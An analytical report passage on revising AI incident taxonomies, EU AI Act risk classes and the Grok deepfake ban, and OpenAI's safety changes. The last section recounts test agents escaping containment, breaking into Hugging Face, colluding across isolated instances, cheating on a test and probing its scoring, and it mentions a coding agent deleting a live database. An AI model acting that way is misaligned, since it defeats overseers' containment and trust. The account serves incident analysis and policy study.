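| Coders can't tell two categories apart, and nobody would act differently if they could | Merger | Separate categories for "fraud" and "scams" |
| Coders agree on the facts but understand a word differently | Sharper definition | Whether "deployment" includes use inside the company |
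| The reports lack the necessary facts | None; record "unknown" | Nobody knows which software made a deepfake |
| The incident has nothing to do with the taxonomy's purpose | None; mark it "out of scope" | A robot's navigation error, in a list of security risks |

An incident can be hard to classify because facts are missing, even when the categories are sound. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for CSET, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 AIID incidents by how the harm came about. In 48 of them, she couldn't tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary AI system or used one built to do harm. Merging the two categories would have resolved all 48, but Hoffmann kept them separate and showed the undecided cases on their own, because preventing harm the developer intends takes different measures from preventing harm only the user intends. This was the better choice, since a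 merger would also have erased the distinction in the cases she could decide.

*The Agent Incident Registry* codes failures of AI agents using a list of ten security risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. It similarly marks 36 records as out of scope, mostly perception and planning failures in systems other than generative AI. Forcing these into the ten categories would have made the list appear to cover every incident.

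Another part of the registry probably does need new categories. It sorts failures into eight groups by how they began, and 23% of the records are in the group called "other". Some of these may be unusual or poorly described, but a group this large could easily contain a common type of failure that nobody has named. Somebody should read those records together to look for one.

One incident that clearly fits no existing category doesn't always justify a new one, because each added category gives coders another option to consider and another boundary to argue about. A sensible rule is to file a single odd case under "other" with a note, and to add a category once several similar cases appear or one is serious enough that people will want to search for it.

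### When to stop revising

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, proposed conditions for deciding when a taxonomy is finished. Their method was a response to what Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, call "ad-hoc" taxonomy building. They call a question such as timing a "dimension" and each possible answer a "characteristic". Eight of their conditions are objective:

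| Condition | What it means for incidents |
|---|---|
| The researchers have examined all the objects or a representative sample | A random sample can represent a database, but not all harm from AI |
| The last round merged or split no objects | Coders have settled what counts as one incident |
| Every characteristic has at least one object | Every category contains an incident, which is a bad requirement for a list of risks |
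| The last round added no dimensions or characteristics | No new misfit required a new question or category |
| The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics | The existing categories are stable |
| No dimension appears twice | No two questions are really the same |
| No characteristic appears twice in a dimension | No two answers to a question mean the same thing |
| No combination of characteristics appears twice | Each combination of answers has only one place |

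The other five are matters of judgment. A taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory, but these aims can conflict. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's harm taxonomy, which Abercrombie and colleagues published in 2024, has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. Hoffmann uses six categories in total. AIAAIC's detail helps somebody looking for one particular harm, but a sample of 200 incidents would average fewer than three per subcategory, too few to tell whether most of the subcategories work.

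A taxonomy can also look stable because coders put all the difficult cases in its "other" category. The MIT repository's coders chose "Other" for 20% of risks on entity, 31% on intent and 25% on timing. Maintainers should report these shares after each round, because a taxonomy isn't finished if "Other" keeps growing, even when the categories have stopped changing.

A low share of "Other" labels also needs checking. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, software applied the causal taxonomy to 988 incidents and labeled only about 1% "Other" on each question. This could be because news reports are more specific than academic descriptions of risks, but the software may also have assigned a specific category where a careful person would have admitted doubt.

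### Why an empty category can stay

The condition that every category contain at least one object doesn't suit a taxonomy of risks, though it makes sense for a taxonomy of things that exist. One reason to list risks is to prepare for harms that haven't happened yet. A category such as "mass harm from an AI-designed weapon" rests on the claim that such harm is possible, and no number of years without it can refute that claim.

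A category may also be empty for reasons unrelated to the risk:

- The harm happens gradually and never becomes a separate incident. Hoffmann gives the examples of AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.
- Reporters don't have the information. *The Agent Incident Registry* has a field for an agent's access to tools, and the value is "unknown" in all 487 records.
- Coders put the incidents somewhere else because another category is easier to apply.
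- It is unclear what would count as an incident. "AI welfare and rights" is one of MIT's subdomains, but people disagree about whether an AI system can be harmed at all.

Only the last two are reasons to change the taxonomy, and the remedy is usually a better definition. For the others, the maintainers can write "no recorded incident" beside the category, with the date and a description of what would count as an incident, so that coders will recognise the first case if it comes.

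Rao and colleagues' comparison of three sources illustrates how to read both full and nearly empty categories. They compared the risks that developers mention in "model cards", the descriptions published with AI models on Hugging Face, with the risks in the MIT repository and with 869 AIID incidents. Researchers wrote a lot about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Neither developers nor researchers paid much attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the incidents.

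The finding about fraud is the stronger one because actual cases prove that the harm occurs. A developer's risk assessment is incomplete if it leaves fraud out. Incident databases are bad at recording harms to governance and society, so the low share for those categories doesn't show that researchers worry about the wrong things.

Even the finding about fraud is limited evidence of what developers believe. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, about 85% had nothing substantial in that section, and most of these still had the template's default text. Only 2,672 cards had a risk section that wasn't a copy of another. Rao and colleagues therefore measured only what a small minority of developers chose to write down, and the others may be well aware of fraud.

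### A hard case: the Hugging Face break-in

For the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, each question in MIT's causal taxonomy has at least two defensible answers:

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI, because the agents carried out the break-in | Human, because OpenAI ran the test and failed to contain the agents |
| Intent | Intentional, if breaking in served the agents' goal | Unintentional, because OpenAI didn't expect it |
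| Timing | Pre-deployment, because it was an internal test | Post-deployment, because the agents were already acting on another company's systems |

The AIID's version of the entity definition refers to whichever entity is "presented as the main cause". This wording suits the MIT repository, whose coders labeled risks the way the original authors described them. But an incident has many reports, and their writers may disagree about whether to blame the agents or OpenAI's security. Coders can choose "Other" for ambiguous cases, but here that would hide the most interesting fact about the incident, that software carried out the attack. A better rule is to name the entity that took the last step leading directly to the harm, in this case the AI, and to record separately who could have prevented it.

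How a coder classifies intent depends on whose goal they consider. If the agents broke in because it helped with their task, the break-in was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, though it was unexpected for OpenAI. The AIID page doesn't settle whose goal counts, since one of its examples of an intentional risk is an AI that people programmed to deceive, and the intention there belongs to the people.

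The simplest solution is to judge intent by the goal of whichever entity the coder has already chosen. The break-in is then either "AI, intentional" or "Human, unintentional". Coding it as "AI, unintentional" would combine the agents' action with the company's intention, though many coders would probably choose this because nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in. "Intentional" here means only that the logs show the break-in as a step towards a goal, not that the agents had human-like motives.

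On timing, the AIID page defines deployment as use by end users rather than just developers, which makes an internal test pre-deployment. However, its example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a coding error, which is very different from an attack on another company. The definition also doesn't settle how to classify harm that a model causes in a test when it is already on sale, because the model then has end users but they have nothing to do with the incident.

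If the choice of entity determines intent, four codings remain instead of eight. One careful coder could still file the break-in as "AI, intentional, pre-deployment" and another as "Human, unintentional, post-deployment", which differ in all three categories. Under the rules suggested here, the first coding is correct if the logs support it.

Sharper definitions are enough for entity and intent, but not for timing. The problem isn't limited to one incident, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside systems during tests. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* argues that a division into before and after deployment is too coarse, and sorts incidents into 13 types across four stages of a system's life. More stages wouldn't help much here, because the important fact is whom the incident affected rather than when it happened. A separate question about whether the harm reached anyone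 outside the developer would record this better.

The domain taxonomy has a similar difficulty. It puts cyberattacks under "Malicious actors & misuse", but nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" fits better, and "Multi-agent risks" is worth recording as a second choice if the agents worked together.

Some answers will remain disputable under any rule. *The Agent Incident Registry* flags records in which it is debatable whether an agent acted, a person acted on its output or the AI was only a target, and it reports how much these records affect the results. Somebody suffered actual harm in 33% of the cases in which an agent acted, or 32% if the debatable cases are left out. Depending on how coders resolved the disputes, the figure could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

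### What incidents have added to taxonomies

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji and colleagues, presented an early taxonomy based on failures. They objected that debates about AI ethics often assumed the systems worked. Their categories covered impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading claims about what a system could do.

AI can also do harm while working as its owners intended. Starbucks used software to set workers' shifts according to how busy each shop was likely to be. The software served the company's aim of saving money, but it gave workers constantly changing hours, often at short notice. This incident doesn't fit any taxonomy that divides harm into malfunctions and misuse, because the software neither malfunctioned nor was misused.

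Hoffmann calls this "integration harm" and makes it one of six mechanisms, which she derived from more than 200 AIID incidents:

| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer built the system to do harm | AI failures: errors, malfunctions or bias |
| Misuse: a user does harm against the developer's intentions | Failures of human oversight: people and AI together fail to prevent harm |
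| Attacks on AI systems: a cyberattack makes the system do harm | Integration harm: a system causes harm as a side effect of where and how people use it |

She admits that intention is a matter of degree, since companies can be negligent or reckless without wanting to hurt anyone. When she couldn't tell, she assumed the harm was unintentional. This is fair to companies, but the unintentional column probably includes some harm they knew about and accepted.

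The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy avoids the problem of missing categories by having no fixed list. If no existing label fits, the annotator creates one. Pittaras and McGregor applied it to 41 incidents and recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when annotators had to create labels, but only about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable ones existed. Open labels work well early on, when nobody knows which causes will recur. However, annotators may invent several names for the same cause, so somebody has to merge these before counting them. Pittaras and McGregor reduce this problem by keeping labels general, for example "Clustering" rather than the name of a particular clustering method.

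Incidents can also improve a taxonomy of remedies. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) starts from MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which has four categories and 23 subcategories and was based on 831 measures from 13 published frameworks. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract what people did in response to incidents reported in 9,705 news articles, and got usable results for 6,893 of the articles. The model then drafted categories from batches of these responses, and the researchers compared the drafts with MIT's taxonomy by hand.

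They added four categories and nine subcategories:

| New category | New subcategories |
|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Restricting a system or feature; limiting its use or access |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Courts and law enforcement; regulation |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation and other financial remedies; limits on market access |
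| Avoidance and denial | Denial and other defensive responses |
| None (added to existing categories) | Incident investigation; training and support |

The researchers describe the result as a 67% expansion, but the number of subcategories grew by only 39%, from 23 to 32. They got 67% by dividing the 9,629 labels in new subcategories by the 14,365 in old ones. It is clearer to say that about 40% of all labels went to subcategories that MIT's taxonomy lacked. This large gap makes sense because published frameworks mostly advise developers on preventing harm, whereas news articles cover the lawsuits, withdrawn products and compensation that follow it. The 40% counts labels on articles rather than incidents, so a single lawsuit covered in 50 articles could have a big effect on it.

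"Avoidance and denial" is a questionable addition. It covers companies that deny responsibility or refuse to remove something, and Popchanovska and colleagues say these responses aim to limit liability rather than reduce harm. Recording them is useful, but they don't belong in a taxonomy of ways to reduce risk. Either the taxonomy should cover responses to incidents in general, or denial should have a separate field. Writing down the taxonomy's purpose before looking at the cases that don't fit makes such mistakes easier to spot.

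A good category can also reveal a gap in safety tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* records whether an attacker triggered each failure, and in 92 records nobody did. In one of these, a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The compilers applied the same category to the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test of AI agents, and found that all of them involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a database without an attacker's involvement. The compilers' employer sells security products for agents and so has an interest in showing that existing tests aren't enough, but anyone can check this claim against the InjecAgent cases.

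### Testing categories on the incidents that produced them

One objection to this approach is that it is circular. If researchers keep changing a taxonomy until it fits 200 incidents, its fit to those incidents is not evidence that the taxonomy is good.

This doesn't matter if the taxonomy is only used to sort those 200 incidents. But if somebody claims that the categories will also cover new ones, the taxonomy needs to be tested on incidents that weren't used to make it. Hoffmann did something close to this when she tested her six mechanisms on the random sample of 200, because CSET hadn't chosen its original incidents at random and the AIID had since grown by more than half.

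This is a real test, but not a very hard one. Unless she excluded the original incidents, some of them were probably in the random sample. Almost any new malfunction can fit a category as broad as "AI failures", which accounts for 89 of the 200. She also coded the incidents herself, apparently without a second coder, and someone who invented the categories is more likely than a stranger to see how an awkward case fits. The test would be harder if people who did not help write the definitions applied them, and if the researchers stated in advance how many misfits would count as failure.

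A small test can also miss rare types of incident. If a type makes up 1% of a database, the chance that a random sample of *n* incidents contains none of that type is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is 61% for 50 incidents and 13% for 200. Even if the first 41 incidents coded with Goals, Methods, and Failures had been a random sample, the chance that they contained none of that type would have been about two thirds. If a test of 200 incidents finds no misfits, misfits could still make up as much as about 1.5% of the database.

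Popchanovska and colleagues didn't run such a test. They derived the new categories from the same articles they then labeled, so the 40% shows how much the old taxonomy had missed but not how well the new one would handle other articles. They reviewed 300 of the labeled texts by hand, which checks whether the model applied the categories sensibly. Different instructions to the model changed the share of labels in each category by only 1 to 3%, which suggests that the model is consistent but not that the categories are well chosen.

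Testing on new incidents from the same database has another weakness, because the same editors reviewed them and much the same press reported them. Testing an AIID-based taxonomy on complaints filed with a regulator would reveal more.

### Keeping old and new counts comparable

The other objection is that each revision breaks comparisons over time. Suppose a taxonomy has 100 incidents under "malicious use" in one year, and its maintainers then split the category into "fraud" and "disinformation". The next year there are 60 cases of fraud and 70 of disinformation. Someone who compares "malicious use" with "fraud" will see a fall from 100 to 60, although the total for malicious use rose to 130.

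Recoding old records prevents this, and the amount of work depends on the change:

| Change | Old records to recode |
|---|---|
| Merger | None, since the old counts can be combined |
| Split | Those in the category being split |
| Sharper definition | Those in the categories on either side of the boundary |
| New category | Potentially all, since its cases may be anywhere |

At 3 to 5 minutes per incident, one person could recode 1,600 incidents in about 80 to 130 hours. That is practical once a year but not once a month, so it makes sense to collect incidents that don't fit the taxonomy and release revisions together. A language model could recode them much faster, but the same model should recode every year's incidents, because using a new model for recent records and an old one for earlier records could create a false trend.

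Recoding works only if the old reports contain the necessary facts. If they don't, the maintainers can code one year's incidents under both versions and publish both sets of totals, so that users can at least see how much the revision changed the counts. They should also keep the old labels. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives each record a permanent number, separate from its labels, and stores the origin of each OWASP label. Users can see that 271 records have at least one label from an earlier human coder, while 175 have only labels from written rules.

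The AI Incident Database (AIID) reduces the need for revisions by hosting several taxonomies at once. Its *List of taxonomies* contains three: CSET's harm taxonomy, MIT's taxonomy, and one called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Contributors remain responsible for their own taxonomies. Researchers who find that MIT's categories don't suit their question can propose another set without disrupting the trends others measure with the existing ones.

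Without limits, this would produce dozens of overlapping schemes. Golpayegani and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) therefore sets conditions for new taxonomies. They shouldn't largely duplicate existing ones, their categories should correspond to incidents in the database, and their definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes. The policy also favours taxonomies whose creators will maintain them and keep applying them to new incidents. Every category needs a unique identifier, and ideally the categories should be translatable into those of other major taxonomies.

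Maintenance is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. MIT's domain taxonomy now has 24 subdomains, but the AIID's copy lists 23 and lacks "Multi-agent risks". Anyone who searches the AIID by subdomain will therefore find no incidents like the Hugging Face break-in under that heading, even if many have occurred.

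## Changing the risk classes set by law

The law limits who can change a legal risk class and on what grounds, whereas the maintainers of a research taxonomy can split a category whenever they like. The EU AI Act, for example, contains several procedures for changing its risk classes, and the EU added a new ban to it in 2026, soon after a scandal.

The Act has four risk levels, which the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets out:

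| Level | What the Act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Article 5 bans the practice | Reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
| High | The provider must manage risks, keep documentation and allow human oversight | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Transparency | Article 50 requires disclosure | Deepfakes |
| Minimal or none | Hardly any duties | Spam filters |

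High-risk systems come in two types. Some are products, such as medical devices, or safety components of products, that fall under other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The risk level usually depends on what a system is for, so the same language model could be high-risk in a hiring tool and minimal-risk in a spam filter.

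### Who can move a use to another level

The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the uses in Annex III through a "delegated act", which the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To compare risks, the Commission considers the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. Reports and documented allegations count as evidence of past harm, so incident records can inform this comparison. But the Commission cannot add a harmful use that falls outside all eight areas, however many incidents there are.

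To remove a use from the list, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't reduce overall protection. A company can argue that its own system poses no significant risk even though the use is listed, but it must document that assessment.

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether either list needs changing. It must also review the eight areas, for the first time by August 2028, but neither kind of review changes the law by itself.

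Only new legislation can change the bans in Article 5. In its first annual review, the Commission said it would consider proposing a ban if a practice undermines fundamental rights, Article 5 doesn't cover it, and other EU laws leave a gap.

Parliament and the Council can also change any other class by passing a law, and Article 7's conditions don't bind them when they do. In July 2026 they narrowed the high-risk class through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component that only assists users or optimises performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They said the old definition was unclear and risked covering too much. They did not have to show that the systems they removed had done little harm, whereas the Commission would have had to show this to remove a use from Annex III.

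### Sorting incidents by legal class

For its first review, the European Commission sorted 3,791 records from the OECD's monitor that were reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act's scope or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About 10% involved products covered by Annex I, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others were hypothetical or involved deepfakes without the labels that Article 50 will require.

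About 30% of the records deserved a closer look. Two thirds of these, or roughly 760, were possibly connected to Article 5, and the rest to Annex III. The Commission gave only rough proportions because the summaries were often too short to classify an incident precisely.

The split looks almost reversed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, which puts 5% of its 1,600 incidents (about 80) in the unacceptable class and 26% (about 420) in the high-risk class. One reason for the difference is that the Commission's first group includes practices that Article 5 didn't ban but perhaps should have. The tracker also uses a different database, and a language model assigns its labels. Neither set of figures shows how much of the harm in Europe involves banned AI, since both databases cover the whole world.

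The other 69% of the tracker's incidents fall in neither of the top two classes. One possible explanation is that the Act regulates the wrong systems, but there are at least three others.

The number of incidents involving a system depends partly on how much people use it. If people use general chatbots far more than hiring tools, chatbots can account for most of the incidents even if a hiring tool is more likely to do harm each time somebody uses it. The number of incidents still matters because one of the criteria in Article 7 of the EU AI Act is how widely people use a system.

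Many of these harms are also already illegal. The most common purpose of systems in the tracker is generating deepfake videos, and fraud is by far the largest group of incidents with malicious actors. A scammer who fakes a relative's voice commits a crime whatever class the voice software is in. Moving the software to the high-risk class would help only if the extra duties on its provider made the scam harder.

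Finally, some harms are not serious enough for the higher class. The Commission found several incidents involving cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowds. Such cameras fall under law enforcement, but the Commission decided not to list them because a traffic fine affects people much less than a criminal investigation does.

Incidents in the high-risk class don't show that its rules have failed either, because most of those rules won't apply until December 2027.

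A better sign that a class is wrong is a serious harm that its duties wouldn't prevent and other laws don't adequately address. Fake nude images of real people are a clear example. Article 50 requires disclosure that an image is artificial, but a label does very little for a woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake nude of her.

### From the Grok scandal to a ban

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to undress others in photographs. The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026) mentions thousands of pictures of women and children, while Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images. Even the lower figure is serious, but a case study would need to establish what each source counted.

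A bill to amend the AI Act was already on its way through Parliament. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties, and according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the proposal contained no such ban. Nor did the first draft of Parliament's position, as Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports. The later dates come mostly from Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) and the texts of the institutions themselves:

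| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | Parliament announces that it will push for a ban |
| 13 March | The Council adds a ban to its version of the bill |
| 18 March | Two parliamentary committees approve a similar ban, by 101 votes to 9 |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position, by 569 votes to 45 |
| 7 May | Parliament and the Council agree on a joint text |
| 20 May | The Commission publishes its first annual review, which notes the gap in Article 5 |
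| 16 June | Parliament approves the law, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council adopts it |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

These votes were on the whole bill, which also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the 174 abstentions in June don't show that support for the ban had weakened.

The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company may not sell or launch a system meant to produce such material. It also may not offer one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

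The rule about safeguards matters most for a chatbot like Grok. A ban on systems intended for undressing people would cover specialised "nudifier" apps but not a general image generator, whose maker can say it has many other purposes.

However, the ban doesn't cover everything that caused the outrage. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, gives the example of fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, Parliament and the Council exclude partly nude images in which no intimate parts are visible. The ban therefore wouldn't cover an ordinary bikini picture, though other laws may apply. The lawmakers probably drew this line to protect things like apps for trying on clothes.

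Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, a German think tank could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites in the EU. That is little evidence of how well the ban will work in the long run, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed regulators to enforce the Act.

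### How far Grok caused the ban

News reports generally attribute the ban to the scandal. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout", and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* places it "in the wake of the scandal".

Parliament and the Council don't mention Grok in the law's recitals. They refer to the "widespread use" of systems that make such images and to the spread of nudifier apps in general. Parliament doesn't name Grok in its press release on the final vote either, European Parliament's *AI Act*. Lawmakers have good reason to write general recitals, since a law that seems aimed at one company invites accusations of unfairness. The omission is therefore only weak evidence against the press accounts.

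The best official evidence that something changed comes from the governments. In May and June 2025 the European Commission asked member states whether Article 5 needed amending, and most of those present said it didn't. They wanted to wait for practical experience, because the rules on enforcing the bans wouldn't apply until August 2026. The Council added a ban in March 2026, before those rules applied. The governments' reason for waiting still held, so something else must have changed their minds, and the scandal is the obvious candidate. Eunews dates Parliament's announcement to the middle of the controversy, which also supports this explanation.

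But concern about these images was much older. Nudifying tools became popular from 2017 onwards, and a 2024 EU directive on violence against women already required member states to criminalise sharing such fakes. Several respondents raised the issue in the Commission's public consultation in the summer of 2025. The Commission also analysed incidents, all from before June 2025, that included enough sexual deepfakes for it to examine whether Article 5 applied. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulating or exploiting people didn't cover the tools, because they don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

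The deal between Parliament and the Council came 13 days before the Commission's review, so the review can't have prompted it. The published text doesn't show whether the Commission would have described the gap so clearly without the scandal. But the underlying evidence existed before the scandal, so somebody would probably have proposed a ban eventually.

Grok is probably why the ban came in 2026 and in this particular bill, while years of earlier harm made the ban easy for lawmakers to justify. The timing fits this account, as it must if the account is true (a "hoop test" in process tracing), but the official texts contain nothing that would confirm it (a "smoking gun"). Minutes in which governments explained their change of position would be much stronger evidence.

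### Why some events change the law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls events like the Grok scandal "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. In his studies of disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills, Birkland found that an event has more influence if organised groups are ready to use it to argue for policy change.

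The Grok case fits this well. Nudifier apps had spread gradually, and many of their victims received little publicity. Grok's images caused a sudden international outcry, and the victims included a senior politician. Some MEPs were also ready to act. UA.News credits the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak with initiating the ban, and The Next Web reports that a coalition of 57 MEPs backed it. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs leading the negotiations, said in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that citizens expected such a ban.

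The timing was also lucky for supporters of a ban. If the scandal had broken in July instead of January, the Omnibus would already have been finished, and they would have needed the Commission to propose a new bill.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did enormous harm but did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. The harm built up over years, one family at a time, and officials could treat each case as an individual debt.

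### Publicity or foresight

Lawmakers who respond to focusing events will tend to regulate the harms that make the news. The Omnibus is good evidence for this objection. Negotiators agreed on a ban less than four months after Parliament announced its push for one. The same law delayed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, including the duties for software that decides who gets public benefits. In its review, the Commission had found that software had wrongly flagged people on housing benefits for fraud, but these incidents caused no comparable outcry.

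The alternative, listing dangerous uses in advance, also fails, because a list can include only the dangers that lawmakers think of and agree to include. Lawmakers finished negotiating the original Article 5 about six years after nudifying tools became popular, and still left them out. They had thought about AI that manipulates the person using it, but apparently not about AI that harms someone in a photograph who never uses it.

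The annual review should correct both kinds of mistake, because the Commission has to look at harms whether or not they are in the news. The Commission found this gap in data that predates the scandal. But it published the result almost a year after the data ended, when the negotiators had already agreed on the ban. It also relied mainly on a database of news reports, so its findings still depended on publicity. And it assumed that anyone in the consultation who didn't answer the question about a list was satisfied with that list, which makes support for the existing lists look stronger than it was.

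This ban is easy to defend even though a scandal prompted it, because the harm is severe, there was evidence of it before the scandal, and general-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards. Lawmakers should be more careful when a scandal is the only evidence, or when the remedy would also stop a lot of useful work.

Chatbots that offer emotional support will be a harder case. One member state and many consultation respondents raised them, and suicides linked to chatbots have been widely publicized. The Commission decided to keep monitoring them. It thinks the most harmful ones may already be illegal under Article 5 and that some count as medical devices, but most of the rest don't match any use listed in Annex III. If they also fall outside the annex's eight areas, the Commission can't add them under Article 7, however strong the evidence, and Parliament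 and the Council would have to pass another law.

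## Changing a developer's safety framework after an incident

A company can change its own safety framework without parliamentary approval, so it can respond to an incident within days. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company has rewritten the framework, changed what its staff do, or only promised changes. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a good case for distinguishing these, because the company published a lot about it and had another incident two months later.

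### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped their restricted environment. They broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network, and took credentials and some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't limited to internal use, also took part.

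OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its account of the break-in. It also asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour, according to an update to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 notes and messages and that 700 had joined the attack. The failure therefore went beyond a single test run.

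METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's account partly supports this. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their motive to find out how the test was scored.

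Task difficulty mattered too. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This comparison is better evidence than a list of what went wrong because it includes the tasks that caused little trouble.

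OpenAI had also missed several warnings. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not link them to the break-in until 20 July.

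Better monitoring alone might not have prevented the incident. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states have asked the company to keep its documents. The subpoena could produce records showing who decided what, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the law.

### What OpenAI assumed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High capability, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. This distinction makes sense only if a model below Critical can't do severe harm while OpenAI is developing and testing it.

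The incident should lower confidence in that assumption considerably, because the agents obtained far more access than their tasks required and nobody stopped them for days. It doesn't strictly refute the assumption, since the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the break-in caused far less harm than that.

It is also unclear whether the rule or the measurement was at fault. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra the company's first Critical model, so OpenAI hadn't rated the research model Critical. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the research model could do. If the research model should have been rated Critical, the rule was fine and OpenAI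 needs better capability tests. If not, safeguards during development should start at a lower level.

Much of what failed was practice that the framework didn't spell out:

| What OpenAI assumed | What the incident showed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring could focus on frontier training and on models that staff used for coding | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in these tests | Monitoring became compulsory for training and tests that involve tools, for models at Sol's level or above |
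| Agents without direct internet access would stay isolated | They found indirect ways out | Several independent barriers, and later no live internet in frontier training |
| Staff would recognise a serious warning | Staff saw signs in May and June, but the tests went on | Staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes |
| Agents would stay within their tasks | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and agents kept going on impossible tasks | Training that also rewards agents for stopping safely or reporting a broken task |

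The agents were already not supposed to reach the internet in July, so the change is in how OpenAI enforces this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company now cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet instead of relying on each agent's environment to block access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

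### Has the framework itself changed?

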